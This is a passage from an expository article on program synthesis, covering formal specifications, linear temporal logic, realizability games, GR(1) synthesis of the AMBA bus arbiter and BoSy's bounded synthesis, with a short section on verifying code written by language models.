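# Program synthesis from formal specifications and from examples, and what each offers for checking AI-generated code

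## What a specification is, and two ways to build a program from one

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. The specification leaves out the steps the program takes and their order, so a synthesiser (a tool that performs synthesis) has to find them. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in the survey *Program Synthesis*, trace the idea back to work on constructive mathematics in 1932. Compilers also turn high-level descriptions into code that runs, and the boundary between compilers and synthesisers is blurry. Solar-Lezama (2018), in the course notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, distinguishes them by search. A compiler applies transformation rules on a fixed schedule, while a synthesiser searches a space of possible programs for one that meets the requirements.

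People often write specifications in English, but a machine needs a specification it can check. This can be a logical formula of the form "for every input x, the output y satisfies Q(x, y)", where Q is a condition that is either true or false for any input and output. It can also be a finite list of inputs, each paired with its required output.

Take a function that receives two integers, a and b, and returns the larger, m. As a formula, its specification is:

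For all integers a and b: (m = a or m = b) and m ≥ a and m ≥ b.

The formula contains no instructions for computing m, but it allows exactly one value for each pair of integers, the larger of the two. Any m that satisfies it equals a or b. If m equals a, then m ≥ b means that a is at least as large as b, and the same reasoning applies if m equals b.

A list of examples for the same function might run:

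(3, 5) → 5; (7, 2) → 7; (4, 4) → 4.

If the integers are 32 bits long, a common size, these examples specify the output for only three of the 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) possible pairs. One can rewrite the examples as a formula (if the input is (3, 5) then the output is 5, and so on), which allows any output for the inputs not listed. A program can therefore match all the examples and be wrong on every other input.

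Q is a relation, so it may accept several outputs for one input. If the task is to find the position of the largest number in a list, and that number occurs twice, either position will do. The input may also need a condition. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, specify the integer square root of n as a z such that z is an integer and z² ≤ n < (z + 1)², where n is an integer and n ≥ 0. For n = 10 the only answer is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The requirement on n is the input condition, which programmers now usually call the precondition, and the requirement on z is the output condition, or postcondition. Manna and Waldinger let specifications contain constructs that no machine can compute directly, provided that they are close to the way people think. For instance, they specify the last element of a nonempty list as a z such that, for some list y, appending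 z to y gives the original list, without giving a method for finding y.

Current tools still use this form. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines a specification as a representation of intent in a formal language, with a signature (the function's name and the types of its inputs and outputs) and conditions that the function must satisfy.

### Synthesis, verification and testing

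Synthesis starts from the specification alone. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the task as one line of logic, ∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x)), which means that there is some program P such that, for every input x, the condition φ holds between x and P's output on x. Here φ corresponds to Q. Given φ, the synthesiser may return P, report that no such program exists, or search forever. Gulwani and colleagues point out that the problem is undecidable in its most general form, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

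Verification starts with φ and an existing program P, so the task is to check whether φ(x, P(x)) holds for all x rather than to search for P. A verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, which is an input on which P violates the specification, but sometimes it finds neither. In *Program Synthesis*, a set of summer-school notes, Mohan, LaFontaine and colleagues (2023) recommend synthesis because people must supply a program, a specification and a proof for verification, but only a specification for synthesis. Manna and Waldinger (1970), in *On Program Synthesis and Program Verification*, used a bubble-sort program to show how closely the automatic deductive techniques for the two tasks are related.

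Testing checks a program on a finite set of inputs, not on all possible inputs. A tester runs the program on each input and compares the result with the output the tester expected. A failed test shows that the program has a bug, but passing tests don't show that the program is correct on untried inputs. Bursuc and colleagues mention Shellshock, a security flaw in the Bash command shell that went unnoticed for 25 years.

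An intermediate option is to have the program check each answer as it produces it. This is easy for the larger of two integers, because evaluating the formula on a single answer takes at most four comparisons. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls these runtime checks and ranks their coverage above that of testing in advance, because they apply to every input the program receives in use. However, they slow the program down and catch an error only after it has happened.

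### Building a program from a formula

Alonzo Church, an American logician, posed the synthesis problem for electronic circuits in 1957 at a summer institute at Cornell University, in work published in 1960 as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*. *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2008) quotes his wording: given a requirement in a suitable logic, find equations "representing a circuit that satisfies the given requirement", or else determine "that there is no such circuit". The second possibility matters because the circuit receives an endless sequence of input signals and has to respond as they arrive, so its output can depend only on the input so far. No circuit can meet a requirement that each output match the input one step later, even though a suitable output sequence exists for any particular input sequence.

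Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes the two players as the environment and the system. In each round the environment chooses the inputs, then the system chooses the outputs, and the system wins if the infinite record of play satisfies the formula. A winning strategy for the system is an implementation that meets the specification whatever the environment does. If the system has a winning strategy, it has one that needs only finite memory, so a finite machine can carry it out.

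This solved the problem only in principle, because the method first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects sequences. The computation this translation requires grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. In 1974 Larry Stockmeyer predicted that attempts to find an efficient algorithm were "foredoomed". Later researchers made more progress by changing the logic. Reactive synthesis, which builds systems that run forever and respond to their environment, now usually starts from temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences over time.

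Manna and Waldinger worked on programs that read an input, compute and stop. They treated synthesis as theorem proving. Given an input condition P(a) and an output condition R(a, z), their method sets out to prove:

For all a, if P(a) then for some z, R(a, z).

The theorem states only that a suitable output exists. Mathematicians sometimes prove such statements indirectly, by showing that a contradiction would follow if no z existed, and such a proof may not provide a way to compute z. Manna and Waldinger therefore insist on a constructive proof, one that shows how to find z for each a. One can then write the program just by transcribing the proof.

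The prover works in a table with three columns: assertions, which it may assume; goals, which it still has to prove; and output, the piece of program that belongs to each row. Rules of logic add new rows. To derive a program that returns the larger of two integers, the prover starts with the goal (m = a or m = b) and m ≥ a and m ≥ b, and with m, still unknown, in the output column. The "or" splits this into two goals, one for m = a and one for m = b. Putting a in place of m makes a = a and a ≥ a trivially true and leaves the goal a ≥ b, with output a. Putting b in place of m leaves b ≥ a, with output b. Of any two integers, one is at least as large as the other, so the two rows together reduce to the goal "true", and their outputs combine into "if a ≥ b then a, else b". The derivation stops there, and this output is the program, because the goal is "true" and the output uses only operations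 that the programming language provides.

Most useful programs also repeat steps. They can do this with a recursive function, which calls itself on smaller inputs and corresponds to a proof by mathematical induction. Synthesis systems from 1969 had relied on a style of theorem proving in which induction was hard to express. Manna and Waldinger combined induction, rewriting rules and the older techniques in one framework. Their 1978 report described the design before it had been implemented, and a journal article with the same title followed (Manna and Waldinger, 1980). *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* (Manna and Waldinger, 1981) then applied the approach to a harder case, an algorithm that theorem provers use to match expressions.

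Strictly, "deductive synthesis" means this proof-based method, while reactive synthesis builds its machine using automata and games. But both start from a logical specification that covers every possible input, so reactive synthesis is also deductive in the broad sense, as opposed to inductive synthesis, which generalises from examples.

Both also yield programs that are correct by construction, meaning they can output only programs that satisfy the formula they started from. Amir Pnueli, the computer scientist who introduced temporal logic for specifying reactive systems, begins *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (2006) by asking why anyone should verify a program if a tool can synthesise a correct one.

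"Correct" here means only that the program satisfies the formula, which may not express what its author meant. Suppose someone specifying the larger of two integers forgets the clause (m = a or m = b). The function |a| + |b| satisfies the rest of the formula, since it is never smaller than either number. A synthesiser that returned it would be working as designed, but the program would give 8 as the larger of 3 and 5.

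### Building a program from examples

Complete formulas are hard to write. Gulwani and colleagues observe that the formula was often as complicated as the program itself, and say this is why researchers turned to examples. *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (1975) describes a program called EXAMPLE that inferred certain recursive LISP functions from a single input-output pair.

Phillip Summers, at IBM, took a more systematic approach with THESYS, a system that worked from several examples. Summers describes its stages in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples*. THESYS first worked out a specific computation that leads from each example input to its output. It then derived the conditions that decide which case applies, and after that a set of recurrence relations, which are equations that express one computation in terms of another. Finally, it turned these equations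 into a recursive program, a step justified by Summers's proof that certain recurrence relations are equivalent to certain program templates. Solar-Lezama judges the algorithm relatively brittle but still important.

Researchers call this approach inductive synthesis, or programming by example when the examples are plain input-output pairs. According to the University of Washington slides, deductive synthesis needs a complete specification and enough axioms about the subject, while inductive synthesis works from partial specifications without axioms but often gives weaker guarantees. Solar-Lezama gives factorial(6) = 720 as a request for the factorial function, but an enormous number of other functions also return 720 on 6.

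### Code from language models

A language model that writes code ordinarily follows neither route. In vibe coding, a term coined by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a developer describes the program in everyday language, the model generates it, and the developer accepts it with little or no review. The process does not start from a formula, and generating text does not ensure that the program agrees even with the examples in the prompt. Lahiri describes such code as "plausible by construction" rather than correct by construction. It looks right, compiles, and often passes a few tests. According to *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), code from language models can pass standard benchmarks and still fail stronger tests.

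Assurance about this code has to come from checks on the finished program. A test is an example that pairs an input with its expected output, whereas a proof needs a formula. In what Bursuc and colleagues call vericoding, the model receives a formal specification and has to return code with a machine-checkable proof. Such a proof covers every input, but *Case study* (2026) cautions that the guarantee depends heavily on how good and how complete the specification is. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) also identifies the specification as the bottleneck as AI agents get better at writing both code and proofs. Users of code written by a language model therefore need to know whether they have evidence of agreement on a finite list of inputs or a proof about all of them, and, if there is a proof, what formula it proves.

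## Building a program from a temporal-logic formula

Hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers run indefinitely, so a condition on a final output can't specify them. Their specifications have to describe an endless exchange between the system and its environment, meaning everything outside the system that sends it inputs. Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) for this purpose in 1977. LTL extends ordinary true-or-false logic with a few operators that refer to later moments.

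### The operators of LTL

Time in LTL moves in steps, numbered from 0. At every step each signal is either on or off. The environment sets the input signals, the system sets the output signals, and the infinite record of all these settings is a trace. The name of a signal, say p, is itself a formula, true at a step if p is on at that step. The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔) have their ordinary meanings. Four operators look ahead:

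- X p ("next") is true at step i if p is true at step i + 1.
- p U q ("until") is true at step i if q is true at step i or some later step, and p is true at every step from i until then.
- F p ("eventually") is true at step i if p is true at step i or at some later step.
- G p ("always") is true at step i if p is true at step i and at every later step.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. F and G can be defined from the other operators, since F p is the same as "true U p" and G p is the same as ¬F¬p. GF p means that p is true infinitely often, because at every step there is still an occurrence of p to come. FG p means that p stays true from some step onwards. A signal that is on at even steps and off at odd ones satisfies GF p but not FG p.

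F sets no deadline, so a trace in which p first becomes true at step one million satisfies F p. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard names for the resulting distinction. A safety property, such as G ¬p, can only fail at a definite step, after which no continuation can repair the trace. A liveness property, such as F p, never fails in finite time, because every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Watching a system for a day can therefore expose a safety violation but never, on its own, a liveness violation.

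### An arbiter, and machines that satisfy its formula

An arbiter is a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, among several clients. With two clients, the inputs are the requests r1 and r2 and the outputs are the grants g1 and g2. The clients must not use the bus together, so a first draft of the specification might be:

G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)

A reactive synthesiser returns a finite-state machine, which consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input, and a rule for the outputs. The outputs of a Moore machine depend only on the current state, while those of a Mealy machine also depend on the current input, so a Mealy machine can react to a request within the same step.

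A machine with a single state and both grants permanently off satisfies the first draft. It is useless as an arbiter, but the formula only prohibits simultaneous grants and never requires one. Two more formulas exclude it:

G(r1 → F g1) and G(r2 → F g2)

Each formula requires that every request from a client be followed, at once or later, by a grant to that client. The machine that never issues grants now fails on every trace that contains a request.

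A machine that alternates the grants satisfies all three formulas. It has two states, one with g1 on and the other with g2 on, and it switches between them at every step whatever the inputs are. The two grants are never on together, and a client that makes a request has its grant in the same step or the next. Finkbeiner contrasts this machine with a five-state Moore machine that carefully answers each request with a later grant. Most engineers would prefer the careful one, but both are equally correct under the formula because it does not forbid grants to a client that has not asked. A user who wants to rule out such grants has to add a fourth formula. *Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Klein, 2018) gives another solution, a two-state Mealy machine that keeps granting the bus to one client and switches as soon as the other makes a request.

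### Realizability

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. It is realizable if some machine makes it true for every sequence of inputs the environment could send. Only realizability is useful for reactive systems, and it is much harder to achieve because the system chooses the outputs in each trace but not the inputs.

The formula G(g ↔ X r), with input r and output g, is the earlier example of an output that has to match the next input. It is satisfiable, for instance by the trace in which both signals are always off, but no machine realizes it, because g would have to depend on an input that has not yet arrived. Pnueli remarks that a specification of this kind requires "clairvoyance". Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *SemML* that a system can satisfy the swapped formula, G(r ↔ X g), by remembering whether a request came in the previous step.

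Researchers did not always distinguish realizability from satisfiability. Around 1981, by Pnueli's account, Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson each concluded that a specification is realizable if and only if it is satisfiable. The programs they extracted were acceptable only if the environment cooperated fully. In 1988 Roni Rosner argued that a synthesised system should meet its specification in all environments, including adversarial ones. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every input sequence at once, and does not assume that a client on a bus is malicious.

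This is the game of Büchi and Landweber, and a strategy for the system is a function from the inputs received so far to the next outputs. The environment moves first in each round, so a Mealy machine can satisfy G(g ↔ r) by copying its input. A Moore machine cannot, because it must choose g before it sees r.

If the system has no winning strategy in an LTL game, the environment has one, called a counterstrategy, which is a witness that the formula is unrealizable. For G(g ↔ X r), the counterstrategy is a small machine that remembers the last value of g and sends the opposite value as r. Unlike a verifier's counterexample, which shows that one program is wrong, a counterstrategy defeats every possible program for the formula.

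The user learns from this that the specification needs to change. Sometimes it contradicts itself, as g ∧ ¬g does. More often it demands something that the environment can block. Pnueli's slides include an arbiter specification in which the arbiter may withdraw a grant only after the client has dropped its request. This specification is unrealizable because one client can keep the resource forever while the other waits. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes a similar arbiter, which may send grants only while an external signal a is on. The environment can block every grant by keeping a off.

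In both cases the repair is to add an assumption about the environment, for instance that a is on infinitely often. The specification becomes an implication, "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", and the arbiter can serve the clients in turn whenever a comes on. However, the synthesiser cannot check that the assumption will be true where the circuit runs. Tools can help find the conflict, for example by extracting an unrealizable core, a part of the specification that is unrealizable on its own.

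A counterstrategy can be a single well-timed move. Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman (2026), in *sweap*, describe a game in which an integer x must stay below 10. The system can raise or lower x any number of times, but it must eventually move, with x at zero or above, to a place where the environment can add any integer to x. The environment waits for that move and then adds 10, which brings x to at least 10.

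### From formula to machine

The classical method translates the formula into an automaton, turns the automaton into a game, solves the game, and builds a machine from the winning strategy. The arbiter is a small enough example to follow through every step.

Synthesis translates the formula into an automaton that reads a trace step by step and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. For G(r1 → F g1), the automaton needs two states, "nobody waiting" and "client 1 waiting". It enters the waiting state when r1 is on and g1 is off, and leaves when g1 comes on. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in "nobody waiting" infinitely often. Requiring certain states to recur infinitely often is called a Büchi condition.

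The automaton has to be deterministic, meaning that its current state and the current signals fix its next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and accepts a trace if some series of choices meets its acceptance condition. For FG p, it can guess the step from which p stays on forever, but in a game the right guess would depend on moves the players have not yet made. Deterministic automata with Büchi conditions cannot express some LTL formulas, such as FG p, so the method uses the more general parity condition. Every transition has a number, called its colour, and the automaton accepts if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. A Büchi condition is the special case in which the good transitions have colour 0 and all others have colour 1.

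Luttenberger, Meyer and Sickert (2019) work through this same arbiter with their tool Strix in *Practical Synthesis of Reactive Systems from LTL Specifications via Parity Games*. Strix runs three small automata side by side, one for each formula. A counter records which client's automaton is next due to make a good transition. When client 1's automaton and then client 2's have each made one, the counter completes a round and that transition gets colour 0. All other transitions get colour 1, so colour 0 recurs forever exactly when neither client waits forever.

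The combined automaton becomes a game between the environment and the system, with one position for each state. At each position, the environment chooses r1 and r2, the system replies with g1 and g2, and the automaton's next state becomes the next position. The system wins an infinite play if the smallest colour that appears infinitely often is even.

Suppose the environment first sends r1 alone. If the system grants both clients, the play enters a dead position, where mutual exclusion is permanently violated, and the environment wins. If it grants only client 1, the play returns to the start with colour 0. If it withholds g1, the play moves with colour 1 to a position where client 1 is waiting. The system may delay the grant for a while, but it loses if the smallest colour that recurs infinitely often is 1.

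To solve the game, the solver works backwards from the colour-0 moves. It first collects the positions from which the system can make such a move immediately, whatever the environment does. It then adds positions from which the system can force play into the set, until the set stops growing. Some of the colour-0 moves may lead outside the set, to positions from which the system cannot force another one. The solver discards those moves and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. From the positions that remain, the system can force colour 0 again and again, and the formula is realizable if the starting position is among them. The calculation ends because there are finitely many positions. Games with more colours need more layers of this repetition.

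Strix avoids building the whole game where it can. It explores some positions and checks whether either player can win even if every unexplored position counts as a loss for that player. For the arbiter, exploring one round from the start is not enough, because if both clients make requests together, one of them is left waiting in an unexplored position. Strix then explores the two positions in which exactly one client is waiting and finds that the system wins. It never needs to explore the position in which both are waiting.

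**Strategy to machine.** If the system can win a parity game at all, it can win with a strategy that looks only at the current position and ignores how play got there. The positions that the strategy uses become the states of a Mealy machine, and the system's replies become its outputs. For the arbiter this gives three states:

| State | Requests in this step | Grant | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
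| Nobody waiting | none | none | Nobody waiting |
| Nobody waiting | r1 only | g1 | Nobody waiting |
| Nobody waiting | r2 only | g2 | Nobody waiting |
| Nobody waiting | r1 and r2 | g1 | Client 2 waiting |
| Client 1 waiting | r2 off | g1 | Nobody waiting |
| Client 1 waiting | r2 on | g1 | Client 2 waiting |
| Client 2 waiting | r1 off | g2 | Nobody waiting |
| Client 2 waiting | r1 on | g2 | Client 1 waiting |

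The choice of client 1 in the fourth row is arbitrary. Strix's strategy requires a grant to exactly one client there but doesn't specify which one. Strix can use that freedom to make the final circuit smaller.

### Why the formula holds on every run

The machine is guaranteed to satisfy the formula on every infinite input sequence, even though nobody has run it on any of them. Whatever the environment sends, the machine follows the system's winning strategy in the game, so the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. The automaton therefore accepts the trace, and it accepts only traces that satisfy the formula.

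One can check the arbiter by hand. In the table, colour 1 occurs only on the two moves into "client 2 waiting", and every move out of that state has colour 0. Every run therefore has colour 0 at least once in any two consecutive steps. No row has both grants on, so mutual exclusion holds.

The argument covers liveness properties, such as "every request is eventually granted", which testing can neither prove nor refute. A request that has gone unanswered for a million steps might be granted at the next one, and a later request might go unanswered even if every request in the test was granted. The proof works because the machine has finitely many states, so an endless run must revisit states in ways that a finite calculation can check.

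The chain also depends on the synthesiser's code having no bugs. A model checker provides an independent check by testing the finished machine against an LTL formula for all inputs. It builds an automaton that accepts the traces violating the formula, then looks for a run of the machine that this automaton would accept. Finkbeiner and Klein do this for their two-state arbiter and find that its only infinite paths are harmless loops. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022) report in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* that the organisers of this annual competition also model check the machines that competing tools produce.

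### What it costs

Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. The problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable within such a bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth on every formula. In the classical method, one exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the other from making that automaton deterministic.

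Some short formulas can be satisfied only by enormous machines, so a cleverer translation would not remove the difficulty. Suppose the environment sends any number of five-bit words, then one last word, and the system must answer whether the last word occurred before. The formula compares words bit by bit, so it grows modestly with the length of the words. But a machine that always answers correctly must record exactly which of the 32 possible words it has received. There are 2³² possible sets of received words, about 4.3 billion, and the machine needs a separate state for each. With six-bit words it needs 2⁶⁴ states.

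Model checking appears to need far fewer resources than synthesis, since its memory use is polynomial in the length of the formula. Finkbeiner and Klein question whether this comparison is fair. A model checker receives the machine as an input, so its complexity is measured partly against the machine's size, whereas the complexity of synthesis is measured only against the formula, which can be short even when the machine is large. This is a good reason not to assume that ordinary specifications are as hard as the complexity result suggests, since many have small solutions. But Pnueli recalls that the result discouraged research for a long time, and Bloem and colleagues write that it led people to regard synthesis as "hopelessly intractable".

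Pnueli and Rosner found that synthesizing a distributed system from a temporal-logic formula is undecidable for architectures with as few as two independent processes, each with its own inputs.

Tools for synthesizing single systems have improved a good deal. Newer translations produce deterministic automata orders of magnitude smaller than older ones did, which made the classical route competitive again. SemML, a tool by Křetínský and colleagues, uses a machine-learning model to predict which moves are likely to win and explores those first. A bad prediction slows the search but cannot produce a wrong machine, because the tool still solves the part of the game it has explored. Azzopardi and colleagues use Strix and SemML as components for problems with unbounded integers, where synthesis is undecidable in general. However, Jacobs and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry had not yet adopted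 reactive synthesis, though it had adopted model checking.

### GR(1): a cheaper class of formulas

One way around the worst case is to restrict the formulas. Generalised Reactivity(1), or GR(1), is a class of specifications built around the form

(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn),

where each p and q is a condition on the signals at a single step. The p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are guarantees by the system. If every assumption holds infinitely often, every guarantee must too. Users can add starting conditions and rules for what may change from one step to the next, which is where most safety properties go.

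Bloem and colleagues solve such a game with a number of operations proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of states in the game. Each operation handles a whole set of states in compressed form rather than one state at a time. N still grows exponentially with the number of signals, so 20 on-off signals give about a million states. But the method skips the translation that takes two exponential steps in the general method, because the user supplies properties that are already simple or in the form of deterministic automata.

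The arbiter's formula G(r1 → F g1) can be converted to an equivalent one of this form by adding a bit that is on while a request from client 1 is waiting for its grant, and requiring the bit to be off infinitely often. The bit's two values correspond to the states of the two-state automaton from the general method. The synthesised system works towards a step where client 1 has no request waiting, then towards one where client 2 has none, and then repeats the cycle.

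GR(1) cannot express everything in LTL. Its implication from assumptions to guarantees is true whenever an assumption is false, so the solver also accepts strategies that make the system win by preventing an assumption from holding. Once the environment breaks an assumption, the resulting system may behave arbitrarily. Bloem and colleagues list this as a disadvantage and point to later algorithms that produce more reasonable behaviour in such cases.

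### The AMBA bus arbiter

The best-known test of GR(1) synthesis is a case study that Bloem and colleagues first published in 2007. Earlier work had synthesised only toy examples, such as a lift or a traffic light. The case study synthesised an arbiter for the high-performance bus in AMBA, a set of standards from the chip designer Arm for connecting the parts of a chip. Up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, start data transfers on the bus, and up to 16 "slaves" respond. The arbiter decides which master owns the bus.

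The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees. One assumption is that the signal meaning "the slave has finished with the current data" comes on infinitely often, since a slave that never finished would block the bus. Fairness requires that, infinitely often, each master either owns the bus or is not requesting it. The guarantees also forbid grants without a request, except to a default master, so the arbiter that alternates its grants regardless of requests would fail. The team translated the more complicated rules into automata by hand. The rule that no new access may start during a locked burst of four transfers became an automaton with six states.

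The specification was hard to write because Arm's standard leaves many aspects of the arbiter undefined, and the team had to decide what they should mean. They also had to add three signals, including one that marks when the arbiter makes a decision, to state the rules. Arm's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version of the specification, which the team took as a sign that people without training in formal methods can read it.

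The synthesiser helped with this work because mistakes usually showed up at once, either as an unrealizable specification or as a circuit that behaved nonsensically. Tracing their causes was much harder. The team doubted that they would have reached a complete and consistent specification without the tool. They then connected the generated arbiter to hand-written masters and clients, and it worked without problems. Although the circuit was correct by construction, this test was worth doing because it checked the formula.

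Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Most of that time went into constructing the strategy, and only a small fraction into deciding whether the specification was realizable. For one master, the generated circuit was about as large as a hand-written one, but for ten masters it was about a hundred times larger, while the hand-written version hardly grew. The generated arbiter for nine masters was smaller than the one for eight, and the team did not know why.

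The specification was short, readable and easy to modify, but the gate-level circuit was too complicated to change by hand. The circuit's size also depended heavily on how the team had phrased the requirements, and other researchers later found a formulation that a tool could synthesise more efficiently.

The GR(1) formula includes no preference for small circuits, and the solver accepts any winning strategy. Finkbeiner and Klein point out the same problem with the classical method. For the two-client arbiter, the strategy it extracts from the game is much larger than their two-state machine. Bounded synthesis, the method behind BoSy, limits the number of states from the start.

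## How BoSy searches for the smallest correct machine

Bounded synthesis checks whether any machine with n states satisfies a formula, rather than whether any machine at all does. For a fixed n there are finitely many machines with the given inputs and outputs, so a computer can in principle always find the answer. If no machine with n states works, the synthesiser raises n and tries again. Finkbeiner and Schewe (2013) point out in *Bounded Synthesis* that this order of search misses no solution, since every finite machine has some number of states. It also finds the simplest machines first, and these are often the most useful.

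BoSy, a tool from Saarland University in Germany, automates the method. Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Tentrup (2018), in *BoSy*, describe a pipeline with replaceable parts. The user supplies an LTL formula, a division of the signals into inputs and outputs, and a choice between a Mealy and a Moore machine. The rest is automatic:

1. An external program, either ltl3ba or Spot, translates the formula into an automaton.
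2. BoSy combines the automaton with the current n into a constraint system, a large logical formula whose unknowns describe a machine with n states.
3. An external solver looks for values of the unknowns that make the constraint system true.
4. If the solver reports "unsatisfiable", no machine with n states satisfies the formula, and BoSy returns to step 2 with a larger n. If the solver reports "satisfiable", BoSy reads a machine off the solution and writes it out as a circuit.

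### An automaton that follows every run

BoSy uses a universal co-Büchi automaton, which lets it skip the classical method's second exponential step, in which the automaton is made deterministic. This automaton can have several next states for the same signals, and it follows all of them at once. Some states are marked as rejecting, and the automaton accepts a trace if every run on that trace visits rejecting states only finitely often.

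Translators for model checkers already produce the graphs of these automata. A model checker uses an automaton for violations of a formula, which accepts a trace if some run visits the marked states infinitely often. The formula therefore holds exactly when no run does so, and the same graph serves as a universal co-Büchi automaton for the formula, with the marked states treated as rejecting.

For the two-client arbiter, which must answer every request with a grant and never issue both grants together, four states are enough:

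- "Watching" is the starting state. One run stays here forever, whatever the signals are.
- "Client 1 waiting" is rejecting. A new run branches off into it from "watching" whenever r1 is on and g1 is off, and stays there as long as g1 is off.
- "Client 2 waiting" is rejecting and works in the same way with r2 and g2.
- "Clash" is rejecting. A run branches off into it when both grants are on, and never leaves.

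When g1 comes on, any run in "client 1 waiting" has no transition to take and ends. A run that ends cannot visit a rejecting state infinitely often, so it cannot make the automaton reject. Separate runs track separate clients, so the automaton does not need the counter Strix used to check the two clients in turn.

### The annotation argument

The finite constraint system has to guarantee correct behavior on infinite runs. It uses the run graph, whose nodes are pairs of a machine state t and an automaton state q. An edge leads from (t, q) to (t′, q′) if, for some input, the machine moves from t to t′ and its output in that step allows the automaton to move from q to q′. The machine satisfies the formula exactly when no path from the starting pair visits rejecting states infinitely often.

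The solver has to give every reachable pair a natural number λ(t, q), called its annotation, so that for every edge from (t, q) to (t′, q′):

- λ(t′, q′) ≥ λ(t, q), and
- λ(t′, q′) > λ(t, q) if q′ is rejecting.

Suppose such a numbering exists. Along any path the numbers never fall, and they rise each time the path enters a rejecting state. Since there are finitely many pairs, there is a largest number, K. No path can enter rejecting states more than K times, so the machine is correct.

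Conversely, if the machine is correct, no reachable loop contains a rejecting pair, because a path could go round that loop forever. Each pair can then be numbered with the most rejecting states that any path enters on the way to it. This count never exceeds the number of pairs, so with n machine states and m automaton states each annotation needs only about log₂(nm) bits. A correct machine with n states is therefore always a solution.

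The numbering rules out a machine that never grants anything. Its only state, paired with "watching", can have the number 0. A request from client 1 leads to the pair with "client 1 waiting", which is rejecting and therefore needs a number of at least 1. Because g1 stays off, this pair also leads back to itself, so its number would have to be larger than itself, and the constraints have no solution.

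Every other one-state machine fails too. A one-state Mealy machine's grants can still depend on the current requests, and with four combinations of requests and four of grants, there are 4⁴ = 256 candidates. If both clients make a request and the machine grants both, the pair with "clash" leads back to itself. If the machine leaves out a client, say client 2, and both clients repeat their requests at every step, the pair with "client 2 waiting" leads back to itself. Either way, that pair's number would have to exceed itself, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable" and BoSy moves on to n = 2.

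The machine that alternates its grants now passes. Call its states A, in which g1 is on, and B, in which g2 is on.

| Pair | Number | Next pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, watching | 0 | B, watching; B, client 2 waiting |
| B, watching | 0 | A, watching; A, client 1 waiting |
| B, client 2 waiting | 1 | none, because g2 is on |
| A, client 1 waiting | 1 | none, because g1 is on |

The other pairs are unreachable and need no number. Anyone can check the table edge by edge, and the four edges together cover every endless sequence of requests. Each step of waiting enters a rejecting state, so a largest number of 1 also means that no client waits more than one step, a deadline that isn't in the formula. *Encodings of Bounded Synthesis* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2018) works through a stricter version of the arbiter, in which a grant in the same step as the request does not count. The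 same machine satisfies that version too, but the largest number becomes 2.

BoSy treats transitions, outputs and annotations as unknowns in one constraint system, so the solver finds the machine together with the evidence that it is correct, rather than generating machines one at a time and testing them like this. To keep the system small, BoSy turns states like "clash" into direct prohibitions and drops the numbers for states like "watching", which are not on any loop with a rejecting state.

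The bound on n only makes BoSy favor machines with fewer states. The two-state Mealy machine that switches clients only on request also satisfies the constraints, so BoSy has no criterion for choosing it over the alternating machine.

### When no machine exists

If a formula is unrealizable, the constraint system is unsatisfiable for every n, so the search described so far would never stop. BoSy therefore also searches in parallel for an environment that can force a violation. It does this by negating the formula, exchanging inputs and outputs, and looking for a machine that satisfies the result.

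The environment is also the opposite type of machine from the system. A Mealy system's output can depend on the current input, so the environment must choose that input before the output is known, which makes it a Moore machine. If the user wants a Moore system, the environment is a Mealy machine.

For G(g ↔ X r), the second search fails at n = 1, because a one-state environment always sends the same value of r, which a system can match. The counterstrategy from the previous section needs two states, so the search finds it at n = 2 and BoSy reports that the formula is unrealizable.

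Since one side always has a winning strategy that a finite machine can carry out, one of the two searches must eventually succeed, but it may take far longer than any realistic time limit. The formula about repeated five-bit words from the previous section would require n to reach about 4.3 billion. Bounded synthesis avoids building a deterministic automaton, but it still takes a lot of computation when the smallest correct machine is large.

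Limiting the number of states, n, also makes it possible to attack problems that are undecidable in general. Finkbeiner and Schewe apply the method to distributed systems, in which several processes each see only part of the input. There are finitely many candidates for each n, so a search that keeps increasing n will find a distributed implementation if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

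BoSy can raise n, the number of states allowed, by one each time or exponentially. Raising it by one guarantees a machine with the fewest possible states. Raising it exponentially takes fewer solver calls but can skip the smallest machine. For example, if n = 4 fails and n = 8 succeeds, the minimum could be anywhere from five to eight.

### Four ways to write the constraints

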